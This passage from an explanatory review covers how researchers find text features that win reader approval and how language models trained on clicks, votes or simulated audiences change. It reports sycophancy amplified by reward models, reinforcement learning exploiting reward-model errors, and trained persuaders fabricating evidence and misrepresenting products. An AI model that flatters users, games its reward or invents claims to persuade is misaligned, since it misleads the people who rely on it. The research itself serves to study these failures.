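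The researchers tried this on Upworthy headlines, excluding the period when randomisation was faulty. They used about 8,800 pairs to find features, then tested descriptions of those features on 4,400 new pairs. Of the 20 descriptions, 15 still predicted clicks after a correction for testing 20 at once. Headlines that mentioned being surprised or shocked won 16 points more often, and headlines about embarrassing or uncomfortable situations also won more often. Headlines that asked the reader a question won 12 points less often, and those that described something good for a community won 16 points less often.

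The table compares HypotheSAEs with three other methods. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random winner above a random loser, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for a different task, telling Republican from Democratic speeches in Congress.

| Method | Headline hypotheses that held up, out of 20 | AUC on new headlines | Cost and time on speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 0.69 | $1.29, 18 minutes |
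| NLParam (neural network with labels from a language model) | 5 | 0.66 | $69.92, 15 hours |
| HypoGeniC (language model proposes hypotheses) | 3 | 0.65 | $11.02, 10 hours |
| BERTopic (groups texts by topic) | 1 | 0.62 | $0.19, 3 minutes |

This comparison comes from the paper that introduced HypotheSAEs, which ran HypoGeniC on its default model, a weaker one than the model that wrote HypotheSAEs' descriptions. The difference in cost should be more reliable, because HypotheSAEs doesn't need a language model to read every text. An AUC of 0.69 is also modest. The paper used only the most and least clicked headline from each test, so choosing between two typical headlines is probably harder.

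They also proved a limit on how much predictive power a description can lose. Let S(feature) be the gap in win rate between texts with and without a feature, and S(description) the same gap for texts that do and don't fit its description. Then:

S(description) ≥ S(feature) − δ

Here δ measures the mismatch between a feature and its description. For uncommon features, it is roughly the share of texts that fit the description without activating the feature, or the share that activate the feature without fitting the description, whichever is larger. If that share is 10%, a feature with a gap of 0.16 keeps a gap of at least about 0.06. At 20%, the formula no longer guarantees any gap. Effects as small as those in the headline data therefore require a close match between feature and description, so the test on new headlines is better evidence than the proof.

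*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to seven datasets of the kind developers use in post-training. Its autoencoder takes as input the difference between the embeddings of two responses, so its 32 features describe how the responses differ. About four are active for a typical pair. A regression then estimates how each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

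On Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate by 19 points, while refusing a request lowered it by 31. In HH-RLHF, a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered the win rate by 14 points. Reddit users preferred definitive, unqualified answers by 8 points. But in PRISM, where people discussed contentious topics such as abortion and religion, asserting definitive opinions lowered the win rate by 8 points.

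These features had an average AUC of 0.67, against 0.77 for a reward model trained on the same votes, so a handful of readable features captured roughly two-thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. When voters explained their choices in writing, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

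The researchers left out maths, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. The method can therefore be used to find that readers reward certainty, but not to check whether the certain answers were right.

### Separating style from quality in chatbot rankings

Arena ranks chatbots by their votes, so a model can climb the ranking by writing in a style that voters like. To correct for this, analysts use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for predicting the winner of a contest between two competitors, with an extra term for style:

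P(A beats B) = σ(β_q·Δquality + β_s·Δstyle)

Δquality and Δstyle are A's advantages over B, and the β weights set how much each advantage counts. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the weighted total into the probability that A wins, with a total of zero giving 50%. Suppose the two answers are equally good but A has better formatting, which adds 0.4 to the total. Then A gets σ(0.4), or about 60%, of the votes. If B has better quality and this subtracts 0.2, the total falls to 0.2 and A still gets about 55%. B wins most of the votes only if its quality advantage subtracts more than 0.4.

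The software estimates each chatbot's quality indirectly, as a single strength score calculated from all of its votes at the same time as the style weights. It can separate strength from style because a chatbot's answers vary in style. If a chatbot wins more often when its answers are long, the software attributes some of its success to length instead of strength.

Arena calls this style control and introduced it in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for length, headings, bold text and lists. They divided the difference in length by the two answers' combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) counts for far more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length mattered much more than formatting. With both controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of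 the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose considerably.

Readers still preferred length and formatting a year later, on a different platform. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Controlling for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first. Controlling for formatting alone moved OpenAI's o3, which often answered without formatting, from ninth to fifth.

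When Arena added tone to the analysis, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask chatbots to make fun of them.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applied a similar correction to a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. It estimates which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been the same length. This raised the benchmark's correlation with Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98 and made it harder for developers to improve a model's score by making its answers wordier.

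The strength score, which the formula labels "quality", includes everything voters liked that the analysts didn't control for, whether or not it made the answer better. If voters reward confident false claims and no style term covers confidence, those claims count as quality. Style control can also remove some real quality, because some long answers win by explaining their reasoning.

### Why a pattern may not be a cause

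Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People see immediately that Brown's small classes probably mattered and that its earlier place in the alphabet almost certainly didn't. But a standard preference model treats every difference between two options as an equally plausible reason for the choice, and two chatbot answers can differ in thousands of ways.

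Scale AI found that voters tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Voters may have assumed that a slower model was thinking harder, but Scale AI also suggests that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. Without an experiment, we can't tell whether slowing a chatbot down would win it more votes.

Upworthy randomly assigned visitors to whole packages, including the headline and picture, so its tests can show that one package caused more clicks than another, but not which part was responsible. For example, an editor who added the word "shocking" may also have made the headline vaguer or changed the picture.

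To show that a feature causes approval, researchers need to make two versions of a text that differ only in that feature and randomly choose which one each reader sees. Steyvers and colleagues came close when they varied how sure an answer sounded. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, had people and language models judge answers with deliberate flaws, and found that judges sometimes preferred grammatical answers to truthful ones. Li and colleagues call their analysis observational and say they want to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

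Changing only one feature of an answer is difficult. Shortening an answer usually removes some facts too, as happened when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the length of their AI's messages. Researchers have to measure what else changed, or make several versions that change different things.

A pattern found in one dataset can also fail in another. Movva, Milli and colleagues compared the same features across five of their datasets and found that flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, another of the datasets, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. The answers seem to have brought up sustainability when the question had nothing to do with it. Dislike of the environment doesn't explain the result, since 75% of the voters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model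 trained on these votes might give lower scores to answers that mention sustainability even when it is relevant.

Analysts can reduce this risk by looking for features within each setting instead of across all the data at once. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) does this when selecting features, so that the effects of a feature readers like in one setting and dislike in another don't cancel out. But the researcher has to know which settings to separate.

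Someone who wants more clicks has reason to find out which features cause them, because adding a feature that only correlates with clicks won't bring more. But a model trained on votes can learn a feature whether or not it caused the votes, as Movva, Milli and colleagues point out. A chatbot may therefore pick up habits that don't please its readers.

### One list for manipulators and auditors

The analysis produces a list of what an audience rewards. A campaign or advertiser can instruct a language model to follow the list, and an auditor can use it to see what a model will learn before anyone trains it. Movva, Peng and colleagues wrote that they knew of no particular negative social consequences of their work beyond those of machine learning research in general. That seems to understate the risk of a cheap tool that finds what makes people click.

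Auditing has produced at least one clear success. Movva, Milli and colleagues noticed that Arena voters often preferred a harmful answer to a refusal, so they reversed the votes on up to 1,000 of the answer pairs where this pattern was strongest. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46% on a safety test where random guessing would score 25%. A model trained on the original votes scored 9%, and the two did about equally well on other tests. The same procedure could have removed votes for confident errors, but only if someone had first checked which answers were wrong.

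Auditors can also compare models' writing without any votes. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists traits that set one model's answers apart from others', such as GPT-OSS-120B's frequent use of tables. For cues an auditor already knows about, simpler tools may work better. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, describe two large evaluations in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple methods at detecting a concept named in advance. They argue that the technique's strength is finding concepts nobody thought to look for. Several of them helped invent HypotheSAEs and so have a stake in that conclusion, but the main results support it.

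Access to votes affects who can find the wording that readers reward. Arena has published 140,000 votes, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* provides the code to turn them into a ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that developers of proprietary models got much more of Arena's data than developers of open ones, which let them tailor models to its voters, and that some privately tested several versions and published only the best score. Arena replied that private testing adds only around 11 rating points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain disappears as new votes arrive. An 11-point lead means winning about 52% of votes against an otherwise equal model. Arena's estimate covers the gain from picking the best of many versions but excludes the gain from training on the votes.

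Scale AI promises not to share the votes behind its rankings with outsiders, so that developers can't tailor their models to those votes. This also prevents independent auditors from checking what the voters rewarded.

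## How language models are trained to produce that wording

Once developers know what wording readers reward, they can get a language model to produce it by instructing it, having it imitate successful examples, picking the best of several drafts, or using reinforcement learning.

The easiest method is to instruct the model directly. A store that has learned that shoppers like exact figures can tell its assistant to give plenty of them. But this is the only method that requires someone to notice the pattern first and put it into words.

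In imitation training, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning, developers collect texts that got a good response and train the model to predict them word by word, just as it learned from general text. A chat that ended in a sale also contains greetings, digressions and mistakes, and the model learns to copy those too. The training data leaves out the chats that failed, so the model can't easily learn what made the others succeed.

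For each reply, the assistant writes perhaps a dozen drafts, a reward model predicts how well each will do, and the shopper sees only the one with the highest predicted score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 drafts will score about 1.6 standard deviations above the average draft, and the best of 20 about 1.9. Extra drafts therefore soon stop helping much, and a model whose drafts are all alike gains little.

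Reinforcement learning instead uses the reward model during training, so that the assistant tends to write a high-scoring reply on its first attempt. This takes more work at the start but avoids generating a dozen drafts for each reply. It can also lead the model to write text that it would almost never have written before.

### Training on clicks: Meta's AdLlama

Meta has used reinforcement learning to improve Text Generation, a feature of its advertising software. An advertiser types in an ad, a language model suggests other versions, and the advertiser can edit them and choose up to five to run. The first model behind the feature, released in November 2023, was a small version of Meta's open model Llama 2, trained to imitate ads that a larger model had rewritten under instructions such as "make clear" or "pose as a question". *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement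 Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes a successor, AdLlama, which was trained on clicks.

The click data came from an older feature that let advertisers submit several human-written versions of an ad's text with the same picture, title and target audience. The researchers made about 7 million pairs from versions with at least 2,000 views and marked the one with the higher click rate in each pair as the winner. They then trained a reward model to predict the winners, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as Arena's rankings. They had also tried training a model to predict click rates directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

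On pairs it hadn't seen, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a weak result, but luck decides many of these pairs. Suppose one text would get clicks from 3.0% of viewers in the long run and another from 3.3%. With 2,000 views each, the second would come out ahead only about 70% of the time, so even a perfect judge would get nearly a third of such pairs wrong. The older feature also optimised which version to show, so different versions may have reached different kinds of people, and some of the differences in clicks may not come from the wording.

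To train AdLlama itself, Jiang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that changes a model in small steps. Each step is meant to increase the average value of this quantity:

r(x, y) − β·KL(π, π_ref) − α·length(y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the ad the model writes in response, and r(x, y) is the predicted reward, the reward model's score for that ad.

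The next term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. π stands for the probabilities that the model in training gives to different wordings, and π_ref for the starting model's probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. If the starting model ends 10% of its ads with a question, a model that does so 40% of the time has a divergence of 0.31 on that choice, and one that does so 90% of the time has 1.76. The penalty is useful because the reward model, which learned from ads that people wrote, becomes unreliable on text that looks very different.

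The last term subtracts a small amount for each token because the model otherwise tended to write overly long ads. β and α set how much the two penalties count. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the ad is true. Staying close to the starting model may preserve that model's accuracy but can't improve it.

Even with these penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising after the ads had started to become repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to overoptimisation, meaning that PPO had begun to exploit the reward model's mistakes. They therefore used an earlier version of the language model, which they chose using a small number of human ratings and a second reward model trained on different data. This should catch gibberish, but it probably wouldn't catch a fluent false claim that people click on, because the second reward model was also trained on clicks.

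The researchers then ran a randomised test on 34,849 US advertisers for ten weeks in early 2024. About half got AdLlama and the rest got an improved imitation model. Click rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.03), at about 3.3% of views compared with 3.1%. The range of uncertainty around the 6.7% is wide, from under 1% to about 13%. The 6.7% estimate adjusts for differences between advertisers, such as their past click rates. The unadjusted difference was larger, at 3.44% with AdLlama and 3.04% with the imitation model.

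Advertisers with AdLlama also created more versions of their ads, 19.9 on average compared with 16.8, though no more ads overall. Jiang and colleagues, who all work or have worked at Meta, take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But Meta's system favours the versions that perform best, so part of the rise in clicks may have come from having more versions to choose from and not from better writing.

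Clicks don't directly measure trust or truth, because people click on ads they believe but also on ads that make them curious or that they want to check. Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to use purchases, which are probably closer to trust, but purchases were too rare to give a reliable signal. They measured clicks, views, and the numbers of ads and versions, but not accuracy. AdLlama is therefore good evidence that training on a commercial approval signal increases approval outside the laboratory, but we can't tell from the test whether the ads became less true. Advertisers also had to select each version before it could run, which may have kept out some false claims about their own products.

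The same method would work with other signals. Jiang and colleagues suggest customer satisfaction scores for support chatbots and performance data for public campaigns on topics such as vaccination. They also propose feeding the results of AI-written ads back into training, so the model could try new styles and learn which ones get clicks.

### Training on changes of opinion

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) describes a much larger project that measured both persuasion and accuracy. The project tested instructions, imitation and selection among drafts, but not reinforcement learning. Its three experiments involved 42,357 UK adults, who took part a total of 76,977 times. Each time, they talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The researchers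 measured changes of opinion in the same way as in the later experiments with debaters.

Software extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. A model with web search scored each claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy, and the researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, the model's scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

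Models were 41–52% more persuasive in a chat than in a single 200-word message. In the conversations followed up after a month, 36–42% of the persuasive effect remained.

Each model received one of eight instructions at random. The most effective, to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible, which the paper reports as a 27% gain. Instructions to appeal to a person's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, did worse than the basic one. These techniques may still work when people use them, because the experiments tested only AI.

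Hackenburg and colleagues trained two versions of the open model Llama 3.1 to imitate 9,270 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but this barely made the models more persuasive.

Choosing among several drafts worked much better. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote 12 drafts (20 in the last experiment) and sent the one with the highest score. The smaller Llama's effect on people's views rose from 5.9 to 9.0 points, and the larger one's rose from 7.6 to 9.8. The researchers count this as post-training, although it didn't change the model that wrote the drafts.

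Commercial models such as GPT-4.5 gained only 0.6 points on average. Their replies may have varied less, leaving the reward model fewer distinct replies to choose from.

| Change | Persuasion (pp) | Share of claims that were accurate (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16, for GPT-4.5 and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o |
| Imitating successful conversations, Llama | +0.3, could be chance | +4.9 |
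| Best of 12 drafts, Llama | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Best of 12 or 20 drafts, commercial models | +0.6 | No reliable change |
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |

When a reward model chose between its drafts, the small Llama was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. They may be right, but their system doesn't quite show it, because the reward model was a version of GPT-4o that they had trained through OpenAI's service. Every reply from the small model therefore depended on a large commercial one, and they didn't test a small reward model. However, the reward model chose only between drafts written under the same instruction, and they expect it would do better with a wider choice.

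### Model size and personalisation

Larger models were more persuasive. Persuasiveness rose by about 1.6 points with each tenfold increase in the computing used for initial training, so a model with 100 times the computing of the largest ones tested might gain another 3.2 points. The two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, even though they were thought to be the same size. The difference likely came from OpenAI's post-training, but outsiders don't know what the company changed.

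Model size has a small effect compared with such changes, but it made a large difference across the full range of models in the first experiment. The smallest model moved opinions by 1.2 points and the largest Llama by 8.7. Size did not reliably predict how persuasive the commercial models were, but their developers had all post-trained them differently.

Personalisation, which means tailoring a message to a person using information about them, had less effect than many people feared after reports that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had targeted voters this way in 2016. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three methods. They put the person's initial rating and written reasons in the prompt, fine-tuned models on conversations that came with this information and details such as age, gender and party, and gave the same information to the reward model. On average, personalisation added 0.4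 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

The experiments were large enough to show that this effect is real but small. A small effect fits the theory that most people respond to a given argument in much the same way, which leaves little to gain from choosing a different argument for each person. Because any chatbot can adapt to what a person says during a conversation, the experiments measured only how much having extra information beforehand added to that. A company that has years of someone's messages would also know much more about them than these models did.

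### Accuracy fell as persuasion rose

Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but most of the changes that clearly increased persuasion also made the claims less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in the next. Accuracy fell in both experiments, but the percentages differed even though the experiments were only weeks apart, so the fall is better established than the exact levels.

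The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, which increased its share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points but didn't make it more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims had no reliable positive link to persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. More likely, making many claims persuades people, and a model that has to produce many claims gets more of them wrong. The test with made-up information was fairly weak, though, because it changed the model's accuracy so little.

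Persuasion and accuracy can also improve together. Among open models with the same post-training, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate.

Finally, the researchers estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, instruction and training. They used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive, then looked at the actual results. Opinions had moved by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in an average conversation. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the shift was 26.1 points. The AI made 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them were inaccurate instead of 16%. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, up from about one.

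### Training against a simulated audience

Few developers have access to Meta's click data or can pay for tens of thousands of conversations. It is cheaper to use language models to simulate the people to be persuaded. The researchers El and Zou, for example, trained models using simulated customers and voters.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases its simulation on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory about a sender who controls information and a receiver who knows what the sender wants. Suppose 30% of a store's phones have 5G, and shoppers buy a phone only if they think it is at least 50% likely to have it. If the store reveals nothing, they buy none of the phones, and if it reveals everything, they buy 30%. But the store could announce that it will put a "recommended" sticker on every 5G phone and on three out of seven of the others. Then 60%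 of the phones would have stickers, and half of those would have 5G, so shoppers would buy every phone with a sticker. The store would sell twice as many phones as it would by revealing everything, even though the shoppers know its rule and reason perfectly.

The theory assumes that the sender commits to such a rule, but a language model writing free text makes no such commitment. Cheng and You describe their aim as truthful persuasion, but their reward formula depends only on the position the receiver ends up taking, whatever the facts are. This is very close to the indifference to truth that Frankfurt describes.

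Researchers trained a small Llama model, the sender, to argue for claims taken from debate websites and other collections of arguments. A somewhat larger Llama, the receiver, gave its position on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". Reinforcement learning rewarded the sender for shifting that position, while the receiver stayed unchanged. Training raised the average shift from 0.21 to 0.38 points when the sender had three rounds to argue, but barely raised it when the sender had only one message. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 produced a shift of 1.27 points over three rounds without this training.

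The trained model also became better at persuading two receivers it hadn't practised on, so it had learned more than the quirks of a single model. But the choice of receiver mattered much more than the training did. Before training, the sender moved one of the new receivers, Mistral, by 1.34 points, more than six times as far as it moved the Llama. The results don't show which receiver is most like a person.

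Cheng and You asked 45 people to read 149 of the conversations, and they found the receiver's changes of position mostly reasonable. But nobody tried to persuade those 45 people. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can make a small model better at persuading other models, but not whether the model would also be better at persuading people.

Newer methods give the persuading model more detailed feedback, because a reward at the end of a conversation doesn't show which message helped. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) takes three measurements of the simulated listener's state after every turn, using the probabilities the listener gives to possible next words. A developer can't do this with a human listener. The method also ties training even more closely to one model's internal reactions, so it matters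 more that those reactions resemble a person's.

### Whether simulated audiences respond like people

So far, language models resemble people poorly in some of the ways that matter most. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared language models with people who had read comments in a debate. None of the models could reproduce the participants' initial opinions, and without those, the models' changes of opinion differed significantly from people's. Some models came closer when given the real initial opinions, but models tended to change opinion more often and in smaller steps than people did. They also failed to predict which comments people would rank as most convincing, which is what a reward model has to do. Cheng and You themselves cite a 2024 study by Durmus and colleagues in which models' ratings of persuasiveness did not match human judgments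 well.

Many earlier checks wouldn't have revealed this. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly tested whether simulated people give realistic survey answers. A model can reproduce the share of voters who support a policy even if it can't predict what would change their minds. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of how researchers validate such simulations, describes other common checks, such as asking whether people can tell a model's answers from a person's or whether the results look plausible to an expert. Cheng and You's check with 45 readers was of this kind, so a simulated listener could pass it and still respond to the wrong arguments.

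Some researchers are trying to build more realistic listeners. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) rewards a model for changing its beliefs the way a mathematical theory of human judgment predicts. Some such theories include biases, such as giving too much or too little weight to new evidence. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) stores the listener's beliefs outside the language model as a set of probabilities. Its simulator splits each message into separate points, updates the probabilities, and has a language model put the listener's reply into words. Both approaches make the listener's reasoning easier to inspect, but the listener can only be as realistic as the theory behind it.

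A model trained on a simulated audience may persuade people less than its scores suggest. To find out, developers have to test it on people, as Meta did with AdLlama. The model's accuracy is easier to check, because fact-checkers can compare its claims with the evidence whether it learned to persuade people or a simulation.

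## What optimising for approval does to accuracy

Training a model on readers' approval makes it less accurate if they approve of inaccurate text more often than accurate text, and more accurate if they approve of accurate text more often.

### The selection argument

Suppose the store's assistant writes 100 drafts about phones and 20 of them are inaccurate. Shoppers can't check the claims and they like good news, so they approve 50% of the accurate drafts and 70% of the inaccurate ones. That leaves 40 accurate drafts and 14 inaccurate ones. If the store trains the assistant to write like the 54 approved drafts, about 26% of its next drafts will be inaccurate. A second round with the same shoppers raises the share to 33%, and after ten rounds in total it reaches 88%.

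Shoppers who can check the claims might approve only 30% of the inaccurate drafts. They would then approve 40 accurate drafts and 6 inaccurate ones, which lowers the inaccurate share to 13%, and a second round lowers it to 8%. The store does the same thing in both cases. Each round multiplies the ratio of inaccurate to accurate drafts by the approval rate for inaccurate drafts divided by the rate for accurate ones. This factor is 1.4 for the first shoppers and 0.6 for those who can check the claims.

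Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this argument for any trait that a draft either has or lacks. Let p be the share of drafts with the trait. Training gives more weight to some drafts than to others, so let w₁ be the average weight of drafts with the trait, w₀ the average weight of the rest, and w the average over all drafts. Then:

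change in share = p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀) / w

In reinforcement learning, a draft's weight grows exponentially with its reward. In the store, the weights are the approval rates, so the change is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.54, or about 0.06, which is the rise from 20% to 26%. By the same formula, training has little to amplify when a model rarely makes an error. If only 1% of the drafts were inaccurate, one round with the first shoppers would raise that to just 1.4%.

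Average approval can be misleading when selection is strong. Suppose 20% of an assistant's drafts are inaccurate. Every accurate draft gets an approval score of 6, while four in five inaccurate drafts score 4 and the rest score 9. Inaccurate drafts then average 5, less than accurate ones. If the assistant writes two drafts and sends the higher-scoring one, about 10% of its replies will be inaccurate. If it writes 20 and sends the highest-scoring one, 56% will be inaccurate, because at least one draft will probably be an inaccurate one that scores 9. A developer who finds that light selection improves accuracy therefore can't assume that heavy selection will too.

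Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They took quiz questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. As the highest-scoring reply was picked from a larger number of drafts, the model agreed with the error more often on those questions and less often on the others, as the theory predicts.

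### Simulated customers, voters and followers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win approval and measured how their accuracy changed. They used two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for Congress, and social media posts from news articles. Each of the three tasks had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. They prompted the models to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

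GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters, who read two messages at a time, commented on them and chose one. The characters' biographies came from a dialogue dataset. The two examples in the paper are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate whichever message the majority chose. In text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. The trained models won between 50.1% and 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions.

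GPT-4o checked the messages for misconduct. The table gives the share of messages it flagged, with the relative change in brackets.

| What GPT-4o flagged | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
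| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |

The 188.6% rise in disinformation, the most alarming figure in the paper's abstract, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. That is a real deterioration, but more than 95% of the posts still passed the disinformation check. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by more than a quarter, although its win rate rose. Populist language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour increased for both models.

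The abstract's other pairings need care because they combine results from different training methods or models. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the rise from Llama with text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, deceptive marketing rose 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

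"Disinformation" here means any number or quantity that isn't in the source text. For example, one article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and a trained model wrote 80 in its post. This check would miss a false claim without a number and flag a correct figure that the model drew from elsewhere. The sales check also covered claims without numbers. One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone.

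Some of the increases may not have come from optimising for approval. Qwen's win rate in sales barely changed after rejection fine-tuning, yet its misrepresentation rose by 57%, from about 9 pitches to 15. Fine-tuning on its own text may have made the model less accurate, regardless of which drafts the audience preferred. A comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen drafts would help settle this. The averages come from grading the same messages three times, so they don't show how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training.

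El and Zou repeated all their experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models gained at least as much approval on average, but the flagged behaviour fell in 7 of 20 comparisons, compared with 2 of 20 for the first audience. Misrepresentation in sales still increased every time, while election disinformation did not change on average. This roughly fits the selection argument, since different audiences can reward different things.

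El and Zou also checked whether people agreed with the simulated shoppers. For 49 products, 38 people chose between a pitch from the untrained Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% win rate in the simulation. The statistical test treats the choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.00016 suggests, but it is still good evidence that the gain in approval carried over to people. It doesn't show that people preferred the inaccurate pitches in particular, because about 97% of the trained model's pitches had no flagged misrepresentation. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrication because they can draw on outside knowledge.

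### A prosecutor rewarded for changing the juror's mind

A stronger training signal had a much larger effect in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026). Two small Qwen models played the prosecutor in trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, which made fabrications easy to spot. A larger Qwen model played the juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. Reinforcement learning rewarded the prosecutor for raising that probability, with a small additional reward for correct formatting.

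With a stubborn juror who started at 10%, training increased the average shift from 49 to 86 points for the smaller prosecutor and from 37 to 86 for the larger one. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. After training, nearly every trial included at least one fabrication, compared with 73% of trials when the juror started at 50%. An audience that is harder to convince may therefore lead a model to fabricate more. The trained models also fabricated more when they tried to sell houses or give nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

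Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 conversations to see what the juror responded to, adjusting for the prompt, the model and the strength of each case. False information and misrepresented evidence were among the tactics most closely associated with conviction, but logical argument was also associated with it. The reward was the same for a good argument and an invented witness if they moved the juror equally far, so it didn't favour lying as such.

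The juror was a language model, so this is limited evidence about people. Hackenburg and colleagues studied people's opinions and found that inaccurate claims had no reliable persuasive benefit beyond adding to the total number of claims.

The models didn't always recognise their fabrications as false. The researchers showed the models their own invented claims and asked whether each was a true fact about the case. As training went on, the models accepted more of the same claims as true. They also made more mistakes when they answered as the prosecutor during a trial than when they answered outside it. A model trained to persuade may therefore become a worse judge of its own accuracy.

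### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether truth helps an AI persuade people. In four studies, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a 0–100 scale. They then chatted with an AI randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. The researchers fact-checked the theories and found that 91% were false and 2% were true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant misleading the participant.

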